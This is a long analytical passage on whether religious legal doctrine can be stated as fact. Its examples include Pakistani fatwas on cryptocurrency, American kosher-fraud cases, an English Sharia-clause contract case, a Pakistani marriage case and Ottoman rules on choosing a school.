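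A prediction is the most clearly factual of the three, and a bank's lawyer may need nothing more. Bilal bin Saqib, who chairs Pakistan's regulator for virtual assets, made one at a press briefing. According to BolNews' *Pakistan Reverses Crypto Ban; 70 Firms Seek Licenses*, a journalist asked him about a possible fatwa against cryptocurrency, and he said he had presented his viewpoint and expected a favourable statement soon. His prediction may prove right, but it would be equally right whether the muftis found a better argument or gave in to pressure. A prediction also doesn't help a mufti work out what the school holds, because he can't settle the question by predicting his own answer.

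Muftis sometimes keep a ruling out of their fatwas. *The Importance of Considering Custom (ʿUrf/ʿĀdat) in Issuing Fatwa (Iftā’)* (Al-Fijawi 2017) gives an example from Ibn Abidin. Hanafi jurists held that a landowner who grows a poor crop on land fit for a better one owes tax at the higher rate. But they did not issue this as a fatwa, because a tyrant could claim that anybody's land was fit for saffron and tax it accordingly. Anyone who took a correct prediction of their fatwas as a statement of their doctrine would therefore have been mistaken.

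### Deriving a ruling from a settled case

Jurists use the term takhrij for deriving a new ruling from a school's existing rulings and principles. The jurist finds the settled case that most resembles the new one and states the reason for that case's ruling. Then he checks whether the same reason applies to the new case or whether some difference between the two prevents it from applying.

Hanafi muftis reasoned in this way about electricity. In Hanafi doctrine, people can normally sell only wealth (mal), which Ibn Abidin defines as what human nature inclines towards and people can store for a time of need. Electricity does not easily fit this definition, because nobody can hold it like grain or cloth. *Is a Crypto Asset Mal?* (Habib, 2026) quotes the Indian jurist Ashraf Ali Thanawi, who compared electricity to water in a waterskin. River water is not wealth, because nobody controls it,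 but it becomes wealth when someone fills a skin with it. If control is what makes the water wealth, electricity is wealth once a company has captured it and can deliver it to customers.

Most of this is description. Anyone can look up the rulings on water and see that a power company controls its supply. The difficult step is stating the reason for a ruling, because a settled case usually has several features that could explain it. Water in a skin, for example, is both controlled and physical. Habib argues that control matters and tangibility does not, and points out that classical jurists excluded open air from wealth while gas in a container qualifies. But air and gas are both physical, so the comparison shows that control is necessary but doesn't show that it is enough for something intangible.

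Jurists who agree on a ruling may explain it differently. Hanafi jurists in the Central Asian city of Balkh let people sell a right to draw water without selling the land it served. Ibn al-Humam, whom Habib quotes, explains that such a right represents an actual share of water. Swiss Islamic Finance's newsletter *Two fatwas, one summer* instead attributes the ruling to Balkh's custom of trading water rights, and adds that the jurists of Bukhara refused to allow the sale because they feared uncertainty. Ibn al-Humam's explanation extends the ruling only to rights over something physical, while the newsletter's could extend it to anything that people customarily trade.

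Hanafi writers reserve takhrij for jurists of high rank, and some Maliki jurists were stricter. Hallaq describes a fatwa by the Cordoban jurist Ibn Rushd (d. 1126), grandfather of the Ibn Rushd who wrote *Bidayat al-Mujtahid*. The fatwa allowed only jurists who could reason directly from the revealed texts to rule on a case without precedent, and it required judges who lacked this ability to consult one of them. Such jurists were not bound by the founder's criteria, yet later Malikis added their answers to the school's doctrine. On this scheme, the first jurist to rule on an unprecedented case has no school position to report, but later jurists who cite his ruling may be reporting the school's position.

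### The disagreement over cryptocurrency

In June 2026, the Darul Uloom seminary in Karachi issued a fatwa signed by Taqi Usmani (the ‘Uthmānī of the handbook on fatwa). According to The News' *Cryptocurrency transactions impermissible under Shariah* (2026), the questioner had bought two books, paying for one with a crypto token and for the other with USDT, a token pegged to the US dollar. Dawn's *Mufti Taqi Usmani declares crypto-based purchases impermissible under Islamic law* reports that the muftis, relying on the research and expert opinion available so far, held that cryptocurrency is not wealth but "merely the recording of fictitious numbers in an account". They concluded that the questioner had never owned the books and had to return them.

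Other Hanafi muftis have reached the opposite conclusion. UMK (2026) reports that Darul Uloom Zakariyya, a seminary in South Africa, recognises cryptocurrencies as wealth on which owners owe zakat, the obligatory alms. Mufti Faraz Adam of Amanah Advisors also disagrees with the Karachi fatwa. The Karachi seminary invited Adam, at Usmani's direction, to present his research. He later published a 124-page argument that draws on Hanafi sources and Usmani's books.

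Swiss Islamic Finance's account suggests that Adam and the Karachi muftis disagree at the first step, the choice of a settled case. According to the account, the Karachi muftis strictly define wealth as something tangible that people value and can store, which excludes a token because it is only a number on a screen. Adam does not dispute this definition, but classifies a token as a right to control a position on a ledger, which only the holder of a secret key can exercise. He then compares it with rights that Hanafi muftis already treat as wealth, such as trademarks and licences.

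Usmani himself helped to establish those comparisons. Habib lists Usmani's five conditions for selling a right: it exists now, it belongs to the holder in its own right and not merely to protect him from harm, he can transfer it, its content is precise, and traders customarily treat it like tangible property. Habib concludes that some crypto assets can meet all five. He doesn't claim that a token is lawful because it counts as wealth. Wine, for example, is wealth in Hanafi doctrine, but Muslims may not lawfully use it.

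Mughal (2026), in *Mufti Taqi Usmani’s Fatwa on Cryptocurrency*, criticises the second step, the statement of the reason. "Numbers in a ledger" also describes a bank balance, which Usmani accepts as property, so that description cannot be a sufficient reason for excluding cryptocurrency. Mughal considers the reply that a bank balance is a claim on somebody, and answers that land and gold are property without being claims on anybody. A defender of the fatwa could still require property to be either a physical thing or an enforceable claim. This would exclude Bitcoin, but it would not clearly exclude USDT if its holders have an enforceable claim against the issuer, and the Karachi muftis ruled against both.

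The reason may therefore lie in the word "fictitious". Engineers can tell a mufti which people can alter the ledger and what a key lets its holder do. They could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the holder owns something real. The muftis rely on experts, and NDTV's *Trading Is Haram* describes their ruling as holding "as of now". But new technical research would settle the matter only if the muftis first said what would count as real.

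Saqib accepts that the right question is whether a digital asset is wealth, but he wants the seminary to judge each type separately. This seems sensible as takhrij, because a token that entitles its owner to gold in a vault has a different nearest case from one backed by nothing. In the meantime, a reporter can say what the Karachi muftis ruled and what Adam argued, but has much weaker grounds for calling either answer the Hanafi position.

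### Hart on open cases

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but the people who made it may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. They cannot foresee every case, and they haven't decided how much quiet they would give up for the children's pleasure. Hart calls this feature of general rules their open texture. An official who decides about the toy car chooses between those interests and so makes the rule more definite. Hart thought that most cases must be as clear as the ordinary car, because otherwise a rule could not guide anyone.

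If cryptocurrency is an open case in Hart's sense, Hanafi doctrine does not yet contain an answer, and a mufti who gives one is partly making doctrine. He has to consider why a sale requires wealth. If the requirement protects people from giving up their goods for nothing, it is a reason for caution about tokens whose price depends on speculation. But if it is meant to let people exchange whatever they value and control, Adam's answer looks better. Swiss Islamic Finance repeats his example of a saver in Karachi who put aside 10,000 rupees in January 2016, when they were worth about $95. Those rupees are worth about $36 today, whereas a token pegged to the dollar would still be worth about $95. This is an argument about the good a ruling would do, and nobody could check it against al-Marghinani's manual.

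Dworkin would object that even a hard case has a right answer, which follows from the principles that best fit and justify past decisions. If so, "The Hanafi school holds cryptocurrency to be wealth" could already be true. But to find out, a reporter would have to judge which purpose best justifies the school's rules. An atheist could try to do this from a Hanafi's point of view, as Raz's Catholic does with Rabbinical law, but he would still be taking a side in a dispute among Hanafis. His answer would therefore not be a neutral report, whether Dworkin or Hart is right.

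### Rulings that depend on custom

Even when a book contains a ruling on the exact case in question, that ruling may no longer be the school's position. According to Al-Fijawi, Ibn Abidin holds that a mufti may and should depart from a recorded ruling when the custom behind it has changed. The founder based the ruling on the custom of his own time, so a mufti who does the same for his own time is following the founder's method. A mufti who repeats the old ruling misreports the school's position, even though he quotes the founder correctly.

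Sometimes the mufti only needs to know what people do. If a buyer and seller agree on a price without naming a currency, Hanafi jurists take them to mean the one people mainly use in that place, so under the same rule the currency is different in Damascus and Kuala Lumpur.

Al-Fijawi also describes a mistake at Jamia Ashrafia, a seminary in Lahore. Someone from Peshawar asked how much zakat he owed on his crops. The seminary answered one-twentieth, the rate for farmers who irrigate, as farmers in the Punjab do. Two days later, the mufti realised that farmers in Peshawar depend on rain and owe one-tenth, so the seminary recalled the fatwa and sent a new one. The muftis had the doctrine right but were mistaken about how farmers in Peshawar water their crops.

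It is harder to tell which rulings depend on custom. Abu Yusuf let people sell by weight some goods that earlier jurists had told them to sell by volume, because traders had changed their practice. A jurist who thought the earlier requirement was permanent could agree with Abu Yusuf about the market and still reject his ruling, so observing the market would not settle their disagreement. In *Between Rabbi and Expert*, a lecture on Jewish law, Abraham says that whether to read a law as fixed or as dependent on circumstances is a question of interpretation.

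A mufti also has to decide which customs count. Ibn Abidin excludes those that conflict with Islamic law, such as charging interest, and he wants muftis to learn the subject from an experienced teacher. Jurists in Balkh once treated a practice of the local weavers as a reason to qualify a legal text, but jurists elsewhere refused because the practice existed in only one place. Ibn Abidin's test for wealth is looser, requiring only that "all people, or some of them" treat a thing as wealth. A survey could show how many people use cryptocurrency, but not whether they are enough to meet his test.

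### Where "dangerous" begins

Deciding how many people make a custom is one example of a more general problem, which Abraham explains with the fast of Yom Kippur. Jewish law lets a patient eat on that day if fasting would endanger her life. A doctor can estimate how likely she is to die if she fasts, just as a traffic engineer can estimate the risk of an accident at each speed. But before a rabbi can apply the law, somebody has to decide whether a risk of half a percent counts as dangerous, or only a risk of one percent. Abraham considers this a value judgement, which neither medicine nor engineering provides the tools to make.

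Rabbis often leave this decision to the doctor. In Pressburg, now Bratislava, the community is said to have honoured the doctor on Yom Kippur with a rabbinic title, since he was in effect giving the ruling. Abraham considers this a reasonable convenience because the doctor is no worse than anyone else at drawing the line. But it leads people to mistake the doctor's decision for a medical finding. He points out that the rule for conflicting opinions, under which two doctors outweigh one, comes from the *Shulchan Arukh*, a sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, rather than from medicine. Later authorities also considered whether the doctor was God-fearing. Abraham explains that a devout doctor gives more weight to the fast and so tends to draw the line elsewhere. If danger were simply a medical fact, the doctor's piety would matter only as evidence of his honesty.

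The threshold makes little difference in extreme cases. If a patient will almost certainly die unless she eats, everyone will call the fast dangerous, and a reporter can say so without adding a judgement. He has a problem only when reasonable people would disagree about whether a patient's risk meets the threshold.

Hanafi jurists face the same problem in Ramadan, when illness can excuse a person from fasting. They can solve it for later reporters by setting a threshold, as they did for a smaller question about fasting. Swallowing a little meat left between the teeth does not break the fast, but swallowing a lot does, and al-Marghinani's manual puts the boundary at the size of a chickpea. Choosing that size took judgement, but a reporter can now look it up. Suppose the books excuse a patient whose illness makes fasting dangerous, but don't say how much risk counts as dangerous. A reporter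 can state that rule and add the doctor's estimate that her risk is one percent. If he also says that the Hanafi school counts her fast as dangerous, he has set the threshold himself.

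## What courts found when they had to state a religious rule

A judge has to decide the case even if the books set no threshold, while a historian can simply report that they set none. Judges in secular courts also try to avoid ruling on religion, so when a statute or contract refers to a religious rule, it suits them to treat the rule as a fact that a book or an expert witness can prove.

American lawmakers relied on this for decades in laws about kosher food, which is food fit to eat under Jewish dietary law (kashrut). Kosher food costs more, and most shoppers can't tell whether a "kosher" label is true, so a dishonest seller can profit from a false one. New York's laws against kosher fraud date back to 1915, and by 1995 at least 21 states had such laws. To punish a false claim that food is kosher, the government needs a definition of "kosher". New Jersey, Baltimore and New York all defined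 it by naming a tradition, Orthodox Judaism.

### Orthodox Jewish law as a legal standard

New Jersey's regulations required kosher food to be "in strict compliance with the laws and customs of the Orthodox Jewish religion". Between 1987 and 1989, state inspectors at a shop called County Kosher found calves' tongues with the veins still in them, blood and a vein in meat meant for hamburgers, and six boxes of a brand of chicken that had recently lost its kosher status. The state charged the shop with consumer fraud. The head of the state's enforcement bureau was an Orthodox rabbi, but so was the shop's supervisor, who said that it complied with kosher law.

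The shop replied that the regulations violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids any law "respecting an establishment of religion". Under the test courts then used, from *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), a law needed a secular purpose, its main effect could not be to advance or inhibit religion, and it could not entangle the government excessively with religion. In *Ran-Dav's County Kosher, Inc. v. State* (1992), the Supreme Court of New Jersey struck down the regulations by four votes to three, mainly because of entanglement.

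The majority and the dissent disagreed about whether the Orthodox standard was a matter of fact. Justice Stein, dissenting, thought enforcement involved "straightforward, objective, factual inquiries". He relied on sworn statements from four rabbis, one from each main branch of American Judaism. All four said their branch looked to Orthodox Judaism for kosher law and that most kosher practices followed a single standard. Stein argued that an inspector could find non-kosher chicken in a kosher shop's freezer without touching on doctrine.

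The majority found more disagreement than that, including among Orthodox Jews. They cited a magazine's guide to over a hundred supervision services, which warned that most of the kosher world did not rely on some of them and told readers to consult their rabbi. Such disputes affect whether food is kosher, because some foods are kosher only if a proper religious authority has supervised them. One of two otherwise identical products can therefore be kosher and the other not, and an inspector can't tell which is which without deciding whose supervision counts.

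New Jersey's attorney general said at one point that the state would not choose between interpretations where Orthodox authorities disagreed. This would have kept officials out of doctrinal disputes, but it would also have protected any merchant with a sincere and unusual view. The state later argued for a uniform standard, under which it could act even against a supervising rabbi who believed in good faith that Orthodox law permits pork. The same standard would let an official overrule County Kosher's rabbi about a calf's tongue, where the answer is less obvious than it is for pork.

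Baltimore's ordinance had a similar standard. It set up an enforcement bureau of three Orthodox rabbis and three laymen, whom the mayor chose from a list that two Orthodox organisations supplied. George Barghout, who ran a shop in the city called Yogurt Plus, cooked kosher hot dogs on a rotisserie beside non-kosher ones, and grease from one kind reached the other. After several warnings, a court fined him $400 plus $100 in costs.

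In *Barghout v. Bureau of Kosher Meat and Food Control* (1995), the Fourth Circuit held a city's kosher ordinance unconstitutional. The city had suggested removing the bureau and keeping the Orthodox standard. Judge Lay answered that city officials or judges would then have to decide for themselves what Orthodox Judaism requires, which the Constitution also forbids. In practice, officials seldom tried to decide this themselves. Lay cited a 1972 survey in which state authorities reported "heavy reliance on local rabbinic authorities" in enforcing their kosher laws.

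The judges differed over how much Jews agree on what is kosher. Lay thought that all branches of Judaism decide this by Orthodox law, and that differing interpretations did not amount to a dispute about its basic meaning. Judge Luttig replied that people can agree on the source of a rule and still disagree about what it requires. Some Jews consider swordfish kosher and others do not. According to a brief in the case, even Orthodox Jews differ, with Sephardi and Ashkenazi Jews reading the biblical ban on eating the sinew of the thigh differently. One group avoids the hindquarters altogether, while the other eats them once a butcher has removed the veins properly. A shopkeeper who asked whether hindquarters were "kosher by the Orthodox standard" would need to say which Orthodox Jews he meant.

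### Salt on a steak

The New York case began in 1987, when inspectors took steaks marked "soaked and salted" from a Long Island butcher's shop, according to the Second Circuit's *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Weiss* (2002). Jewish law forbids eating blood, so butchers soak and salt meat to draw it out. A laboratory did not find much more salt on the outside of the steaks than on the inside, and the state concluded that they had not been soaked and salted "according to orthodox Hebrew religious requirements".

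The owners, the Yarmeisch family, wrote back that they soaked each steak for half an hour, salted it for an hour, rinsed it, and then cut off the fat and the dark outer meat. If so, they may have trimmed away the salted surface. Their supervisor, a rabbi of the Conservative branch of Judaism, had approved the method. They asked the state how to correct any fault in it. The state filed a civil complaint without directly answering them, and they paid a $300 fine.

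The amount of salt in a steak is a plain fact, but it shows a breach of Orthodox law only if we know what that law says about rinsing and trimming, and the laboratory couldn't establish that. A similar problem arose a year later, when inspectors said that soaking lamb tongues in salt water had made them "irreversibly non-kosher". The owners answered that their rabbi had certified the tongues. The state replied that, in any event, the shop had not removed the veins properly.

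In court, New York tried to make the question about what the seller believed. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, the state's lawyer told the trial judge that officials took "kosher" to mean whatever the seller believed in good faith that it meant. The judge asked why, in that case, the state had cited the shop for violating Orthodox Hebrew requirements. Baltimore had made a similar argument, relying on a ruling by Maryland's highest court that nobody could be convicted for selling food he sincerely believed to be kosher. The Fourth Circuit thought that prosecutions would still entangle the city with Orthodox leaders. A seller's sincerity is a question of fact that juries regularly decide, but knowing that the butcher was sincere does little to help a shopper who wants kosher meat.

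Rabbi Moshe Tendler, who spent three decades on New York's advisory board for kosher food, told Religion News Service (1996) that the board avoided any case involving a disagreement within Jewish law and accepted food if there was some defence of it as kosher. This is a sensible way to limit the problem, but the board still had to decide which defences counted. The state fined the Yarmeisches over their steaks even though a rabbi had defended the meat as kosher.

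The Second Circuit struck down New York's legal definition of "kosher" in 2002. The court later said it did so because the law had adopted one branch of Judaism's understanding of the word and had prevented people from labelling food as kosher if it did not meet that branch's requirements. All six rabbis on the state's advisory board were Orthodox.

### Whether the Constitution explains the results

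These judgments arguably show only what American governments are allowed to do, although they seem to show that a religious standard isn't factual enough for a court to apply. A constitution can forbid officials to enforce a religious rule even if everybody knows exactly what the rule is.

The New Jersey majority held that kosher laws are religious "whether they are ambiguous or not and whether they are disputed or not", and that clarity cannot turn a religious doctrine into a secular one. In the Baltimore case, the judgment records no dispute about whether grease from non-kosher meat had made Barghout's hot dogs non-kosher, but the court still struck down the ordinance. If the answer was clear, the court can't have struck it down because the answer was uncertain.

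The reply is right about the holdings. A historian could tell Barghout what Orthodox law says about his rotisserie, and neither the First Amendment nor the three judgments would prevent it. The states' reliance on rabbis doesn't prove that the standard wasn't factual, since courts rely on chemists too. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the US Supreme Court also said that it had abandoned the constitutional test from *Lemon*, although American courts still may not decide disputed questions of religious doctrine. A later court might therefore reach the same result for different reasons, but that would not change whether Orthodox law has a definite answer about steak.

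But the evidence the judges collected is useful apart from their holdings. County Kosher's rabbi and the state's rabbi were both Orthodox, yet they disagreed about whether one shop complied. The dispute about hindquarters would remain even if the First Amendment didn't exist. Stein is probably right that most inspections raise no such dispute, and the majority did not show otherwise. The Orthodox standard was clear in many cases, but in some it left officials to choose between Orthodox authorities. The courts rejected the whole standard, rather than only its disputed parts, because of the Constitution.

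### Naming the certifier

New Jersey's court and the Fourth Circuit both suggested the alternative of making sellers disclose why they call their food kosher. Many products already carry the mark of a private agency, such as the "U" of the Union of Orthodox Jewish Congregations of America. The state can prosecute a seller who uses such a mark without the agency's approval. The New Jersey judges compared such misuse to falsely claiming that a laboratory had tested a product or that a consumer magazine had endorsed it.

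New York adopted this approach in 2004 with a law that doesn't define "kosher". Anyone who certifies food as kosher must register with the state. A shop that prepares kosher food must display a form with its certifier's name, affiliation, education and number of visits. The shop must also state on the form whether its meat is soaked and salted, and describe the process. If it also sells non-kosher food, it must state whether it uses separate ovens and utensils. It keeps a log in which the certifier signs and dates each visit.

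The Yarmeisches sued again and lost. In the Second Circuit's *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Hooker* (2012), they pointed out that inspectors could check "the accuracy of any information" supplied under the law, and argued that this included whether the food was kosher. They said one inspector had told them it was his job to verify this. The court read the provision as letting inspectors check only whether the information on file was correct. The legislature had adopted no position on what is kosher, so inspectors had no standard to check the food against.

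An inspector enforcing the old law at the Yarmeisches' shop needed a view on whether a butcher may trim a steak after salting it. Now he needs to know whether Rabbi William Berman, their certifier, has registered and signed the log, and Berman's view on trimming doesn't affect the answer. A writer for FindLaw had made the same distinction in 2002. She argued that whether the named person or group really certified the food is a question of fact, so outlawing false claims about it raises no First Amendment problem. She added that the old standard had apparently not reassured Orthodox shoppers, and that for them the real opportunity for fraud lay in false claims about who had certified the food.

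The new law works only if the certifier is a named person or organisation. If a label said "certified by an Orthodox rabbi" and someone complained that the certifier wasn't really Orthodox, the court would again face a religious question. New Jersey's judges had already held, in a case about a synagogue, that only religious authorities can determine the duties of an "orthodox rabbi". "Certified by Rabbi Berman" avoids the problem because a court can establish who he is and what he signed without assessing his religious standing.

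The Yarmeisches objected that the labels were a "meaningless exercise", since a seller may call food kosher by any criteria he chooses. The Second Circuit accepted that a seller may choose his own standard and certifier, but thought that shoppers could examine the certifier's details and decide for themselves. This helps shoppers who know the certifiers, of whom there are many. A shopper who only wants to know whether the meat is kosher is accurately told who certified it, but that doesn't answer the question. It even seems to follow that a rabbi who believed pork was kosher could register and certify it. The state has made its own task factual by leaving the religious judgement to the certifier and the choice of certifier to the shopper. A reporter does much the same when he names Ibn Abidin rather than the Hanafi school.

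### "The principles of the Glorious Sharia'a"

England has an established church and no Establishment Clause, so if the American constitution were the only obstacle to applying a religious standard, an English court should have found it easier. In *Shamil Bank of Bahrain v. Beximco Pharmaceuticals* (2004), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether to apply such a standard to a commercial contract.

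Shamil Bank, an Islamic bank, had financed a group of Bangladeshi companies. Islamic law forbids interest, so the agreements took the form of sales and leases, with the bank's return built into the price or the rent. When the bank sued to recover its money, the companies argued that the agreements were really loans at interest and therefore void. They relied on a clause under which English law governed the contract "subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a". They read this to mean that the bank could recover only if the agreements were valid under both Islamic and English law.

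Each side called an expert on Islamic law. The experts agreed that Islamic law bans interest, but disagreed about how strictly the ban applied to modern banking, and so about the agreements in question. An English judge could decide which expert was more convincing, as he would with two engineers. Lord Justice Potter held that the court did not have to decide between them. Under the treaty on contract law that then applied, the parties could choose only the law of a country to govern their contract, and Sharia is not the law of a country.

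The companies also argued that they had copied the Islamic rules on interest into the contract. Parties to an English contract may copy in rules from elsewhere, such as particular articles of the French civil code, and these then work like any other term. Potter answered that this works only if the parties identify the rules they mean. A general reference to the principles of Sharia did not do so, particularly when those principles were a matter of controversy. He thought it improbable that the parties had wanted a secular court to settle that controversy. He read the words as a statement of the religious principles on which the bank claimed to do business, and the companies had to pay.

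The treaty point would have ruled out even an uncontroversial religious code, so it does not bear on whether Islamic law has determinate answers. The point about copying does, because the court would have applied a listed set of rules but refused to apply "principles" when someone would first have had to decide what they were. That reason does not depend on the separation of church and state.

Shamil Bank also had a religious board, which monitored whether its business complied with Sharia. The contract did not make the board's approval a condition of payment. If it had, the judge would only have had to find out whether the board had approved the agreements, and the experts would not have been needed. The companies might have disliked that arrangement, since the board belonged to the bank. But it would have given the court a question it could answer, as New York's registration form did.

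### Saima Waheed's marriage

Pakistani judges have to state Islamic law because Pakistan's courts apply it to Muslim marriages. In 1996 Saima Waheed, a student in her early twenties, married a college lecturer in Lahore without the consent of her father, Abdul Waheed. She took refuge in a women's shelter connected with the human rights lawyer Asma Jahangir. Her father contested the marriage, and three judges of the Lahore High Court had to decide whether an adult woman could validly marry without her guardian's consent.

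Judges in the region had two precedents for such a question. In *Aga Mahomed v. Koolsom Beebee* (1897), the Privy Council, then the highest court for British India, warned judges against preferring their own reading of the Qur'an to the express rulings of ancient and authoritative commentators. On that approach, a judge reports what the jurists held. But in *Khurshid Bibi v. Muhammad Amin* (1967), Pakistan's Supreme Court relied on its own reading of the Qur'an and hadith, which is closer to a jurist's work. It let a wife obtain a divorce without her husband's agreement, which Hanafi jurists had required.

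In 1997, two of three judges held that Saima Waheed's marriage was valid. They treated the established position, that an adult Hanafi woman may conclude her own marriage, as the law that Pakistani courts apply. One of them, Justice Ramday, disapproved of secret courtship and called for legislation to discourage it, but he separated what the law was from what he thought it should be, as a neutral reporter would. The third judge, Justice Chaudhry, held that the marriage was invalid without the guardian's consent, drawing on the Qur'an, hadith and the duty children owe their parents.

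The court's split does not mean that the Hanafi position on adult women is obscure. A judge who thinks the absence of consent alone makes the marriage void has departed from that position, whatever he says about it. In his dissent, Chaudhry therefore seems to answer "Is the marriage valid in Islam?" rather than "What does the Hanafi school hold?" The court's difficulty was that Pakistani law did not clearly limit judges to the second question.

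According to Hafeez, the majority's answer was also an incomplete report, because the Pakistani courts left out the rule's two provisos. A judge who applied them and found the husband unsuitable would have to choose between the two transmissions from Abu Hanifa, even if he had no doubt that an adult woman may marry without her guardian.

The Supreme Court dismissed the father's appeal in 2003. It relied in part on a 1981 decision by the Federal Shariat Court, which reviews whether Pakistani laws conform to the requirements of Islam. That decision held that an adult woman's free consent is sufficient. A judge in a later case can cite these two decisions instead of weighing al-Marghinani against Ibn Abidin. This makes his job more factual, but he is reporting the position of Pakistan's courts, which now differs from the Hanafi school's if Hafeez is right about the provisos.

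### Foreign law as a fact

Courts also report rules of foreign law without being bound by them. When an English court decides whether a contract is valid under French law, it treats the content of French law as a fact. Lord Mansfield explained in *Mostyn v. Fabrigas* (1774) that courts learn foreign laws by having them proved as facts. The parties call experts, who explain the French rule and can be cross-examined. If the experts disagree, the judge may read the statutes and cases they cite but may not do his own research.

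This looks like a model for religious law. An expert on Hanafi doctrine could give evidence just as an expert on French law does, and need not be a Muslim. But English lawyers call foreign law a fact mainly to settle who has to prove it and how. An English judge is expected to know English law without a witness to explain it, but he isn't expected to know French law. A question of fact in this sense can still require difficult interpretation. English judges describe foreign law as a peculiar kind of fact, and in 1920 Parliament moved questions of foreign law from juries, who decide ordinary facts, to judges.

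Some other legal systems no longer treat foreign law as a fact. In the United States, Rule 44.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has made the content of foreign law a question of law since 1966. A federal judge may consult any relevant source, whether or not a party has supplied it, and an appeals court can consider the question afresh. German judges may also look beyond the parties' evidence. Supporters of this approach argue that finding a foreign rule means reading statutes and cases and working out how they fit together, as judges do with their own law. A witness paid by one side to explain French law also has a motive to find the reading that suits that side.

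In *Bodum v. La Cafetière* (2010), a dispute over a coffee maker and a contract under French law, American judges disagreed about how to determine foreign law. Judge Easterbrook, writing for a federal appeals court, preferred published English-language sources on French law to the parties' experts, and Judge Posner agreed at length. Judge Wood accepted the result but warned that judges who read foreign law for themselves may miss what a trained lawyer from that country would see. Someone who reads al-Marghinani only in Hamilton's translation runs the same risk.

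When two experts disagree about French law, an English judge makes a "finding of fact" and an American judge with the same evidence makes a "ruling of law", but both have to decide which reading is better. Their task is easier than that of a judge who must report Hanafi or Orthodox Jewish law, because France has legislators and courts that can settle a disputed point for everyone under French law. An expert can often end the argument by producing a recent judgment of France's highest civil court, but the Hanafi school has no such court. An English judge who needs to know whether a wedding in Lahore was valid will ask an expert on Pakistani law, who can cite the decision in Saima Waheed's case. If he asked an expert on Hanafi doctrine instead, he may have to choose between two transmissions from Abu Hanifa.

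## Who chooses the school

A judge who calls an expert on Hanafi doctrine has already chosen which school to consult, and the expert can answer accurately even if that choice was wrong. When a Hanafi husband asked Sedick about his marriage to a Shafi'i woman, Sedick could have answered correctly that the Hanafi school considered the marriage valid, but stopping there would have favoured the husband's school over the wife's.

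People choose the school in at least four ways. The questioner may name it, as al-Kawthari's did. The answerer may infer it from the questioner's country or family, or apply a default school to everyone who doesn't name one. A state may also tell its judges which school to apply.

Inferring a person's school from their country has a traditional defence. In *Following A Madhhab*, Usmani, Murad and colleagues quote the eighteenth-century Indian scholar Wali Allah al-Dihlawi, who held that an uneducated Muslim in India or Central Asia, with no scholar or book of another school within reach, had to follow Abu Hanifa. He did not apply this to people in Mecca and Medina, who could easily learn about all the schools. His argument depends on a lack of access to other schools, so it is weaker now that a woman in Lahore can read a Shafi'i fatwa on her phone. Someone answering her question may still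 guess that she is a Hanafi because most of her neighbours are, but he could ask her.

A common default is the mufti's own school. IslamOnline's *Can I Follow Another School of Fiqh?* quotes the European Council for Fatwa and Research as saying that a layman should follow the school of whoever is qualified to give him a fatwa. Under this rule, a questioner who picks a mufti also picks a school, perhaps without knowing it. The user of an AI system that leans towards one school is in a similar position.

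### Ottoman judges and the soundest opinion

The Ottoman Empire made the Hanafi school official. Peters (2021), in *Resmi Bir Mezhep Olmak Ne Anlama Gelir?*, quotes the standard letter of appointment, which required a judge to study the questions on which Hanafi authorities differed, find the soundest opinion and act on it. In 1537 the sultan forbade judges in Anatolia and the Balkans to follow Shafi'i opinions. People had turned to Shafi'i judges so that a woman could seek a divorce if her husband had disappeared and left her nothing to live on.

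Sometimes the sultan chose among Hanafi opinions too. According to Sacred Texts' *The Universality of The Law*, judges received an order in 1544 not to accept any marriage contract without the guardian's permission. Peters traces this to al-Shaybani's opinion that the marriage depends on the guardian's consent even if the husband is a suitable match. He suggests that the rule was practical because judges no longer had to investigate the husband. Ekrem Buğra Ekinci's *The Official Madhhab of the Ottoman Empire* gives another reason, an increase in kidnappings of girls. According to al-Kawthari, the Hanafi school considers a woman validly married if she marries a suitable man without her guardian's consent. An Ottoman court following the 1544 order would have rejected that marriage, also on the basis of a Hanafi opinion.

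Someone asked Ebu's-Su'ud, the Ottoman Empire's chief mufti from 1545 to 1574, whether a judge could follow another doctrine to uphold a marriage whose validity jurists disputed. He replied that the verdict would be invalid. Judges got their authority from the ruler, and the ruler had told them to use the soundest opinion. The school an Ottoman judge had to follow was therefore a fact about his job, which a historian can check by finding the ruler's order.

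The sultan's right to bind his judges to Hanafi law depended on a Hanafi rule. Peters reports that the other schools did not let a ruler bind a judge to one school, and treated either the condition or the whole appointment as void. Hanafi jurists allowed it if the judge already belonged to that school.

After conquering Syria and Egypt in 1516–17, the Ottomans kept judges of the other schools there as deputies to Hanafi judges. Litigants could benefit from choosing between schools. A woman whose husband had divorced her irrevocably would claim maintenance before a Hanafi judge, because only Hanafis gave her the full amount. A wife whose husband had deserted her but left property for her maintenance could get a divorce only from a Hanbali judge. The sultan then barred judges from hearing a case if the defendant objected to the court, which gave defendants a say in which school's rules applied.

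The drafters of some modern codes chose a school separately for each rule. Ekrem Buğra Ekinci says that the drafters of the Ottoman family decree of 1917 mixed rulings from all four schools. According to a translator's note in Peters, they based the ban on marrying off minors on the views of early jurists such as Ibn Shubruma, who belonged to none of the four schools. A judge could cite an article of the decree, but the decree as a whole didn't follow any one school's doctrine.

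### Whether a lay follower must keep to one school

Where no state has chosen a school, the lay follower may have to choose one, and Hanafi writers disagree about how free she is. Rahman (2014), in *The Obligation of Adhering to a Single Madhhab in All Its Rulings*, argues that lay people have had to follow one school in everything since jurists codified the schools, in about the tenth century. Before then, a questioner seldom knew of more than one answer. Once she could compare several, she could usually find one that suited her, so religious law would in effect no longer oblige her to do anything. Rahman says she may be able to judge which school is better overall, but not point by point, so only her desires could explain why she switched. This last inference seems hasty, because she might switch on the advice of a scholar she trusts.

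Rahman cites al-Marghinani's ruling about a Hanafi who had said that any woman he married would be divorced. In Hanafi doctrine, the divorce takes effect when he marries, but in Shafi'i doctrine it does not. Al-Marghinani holds that if a Shafi'i mufti tells the man he is still married, that fatwa carries no weight for him.

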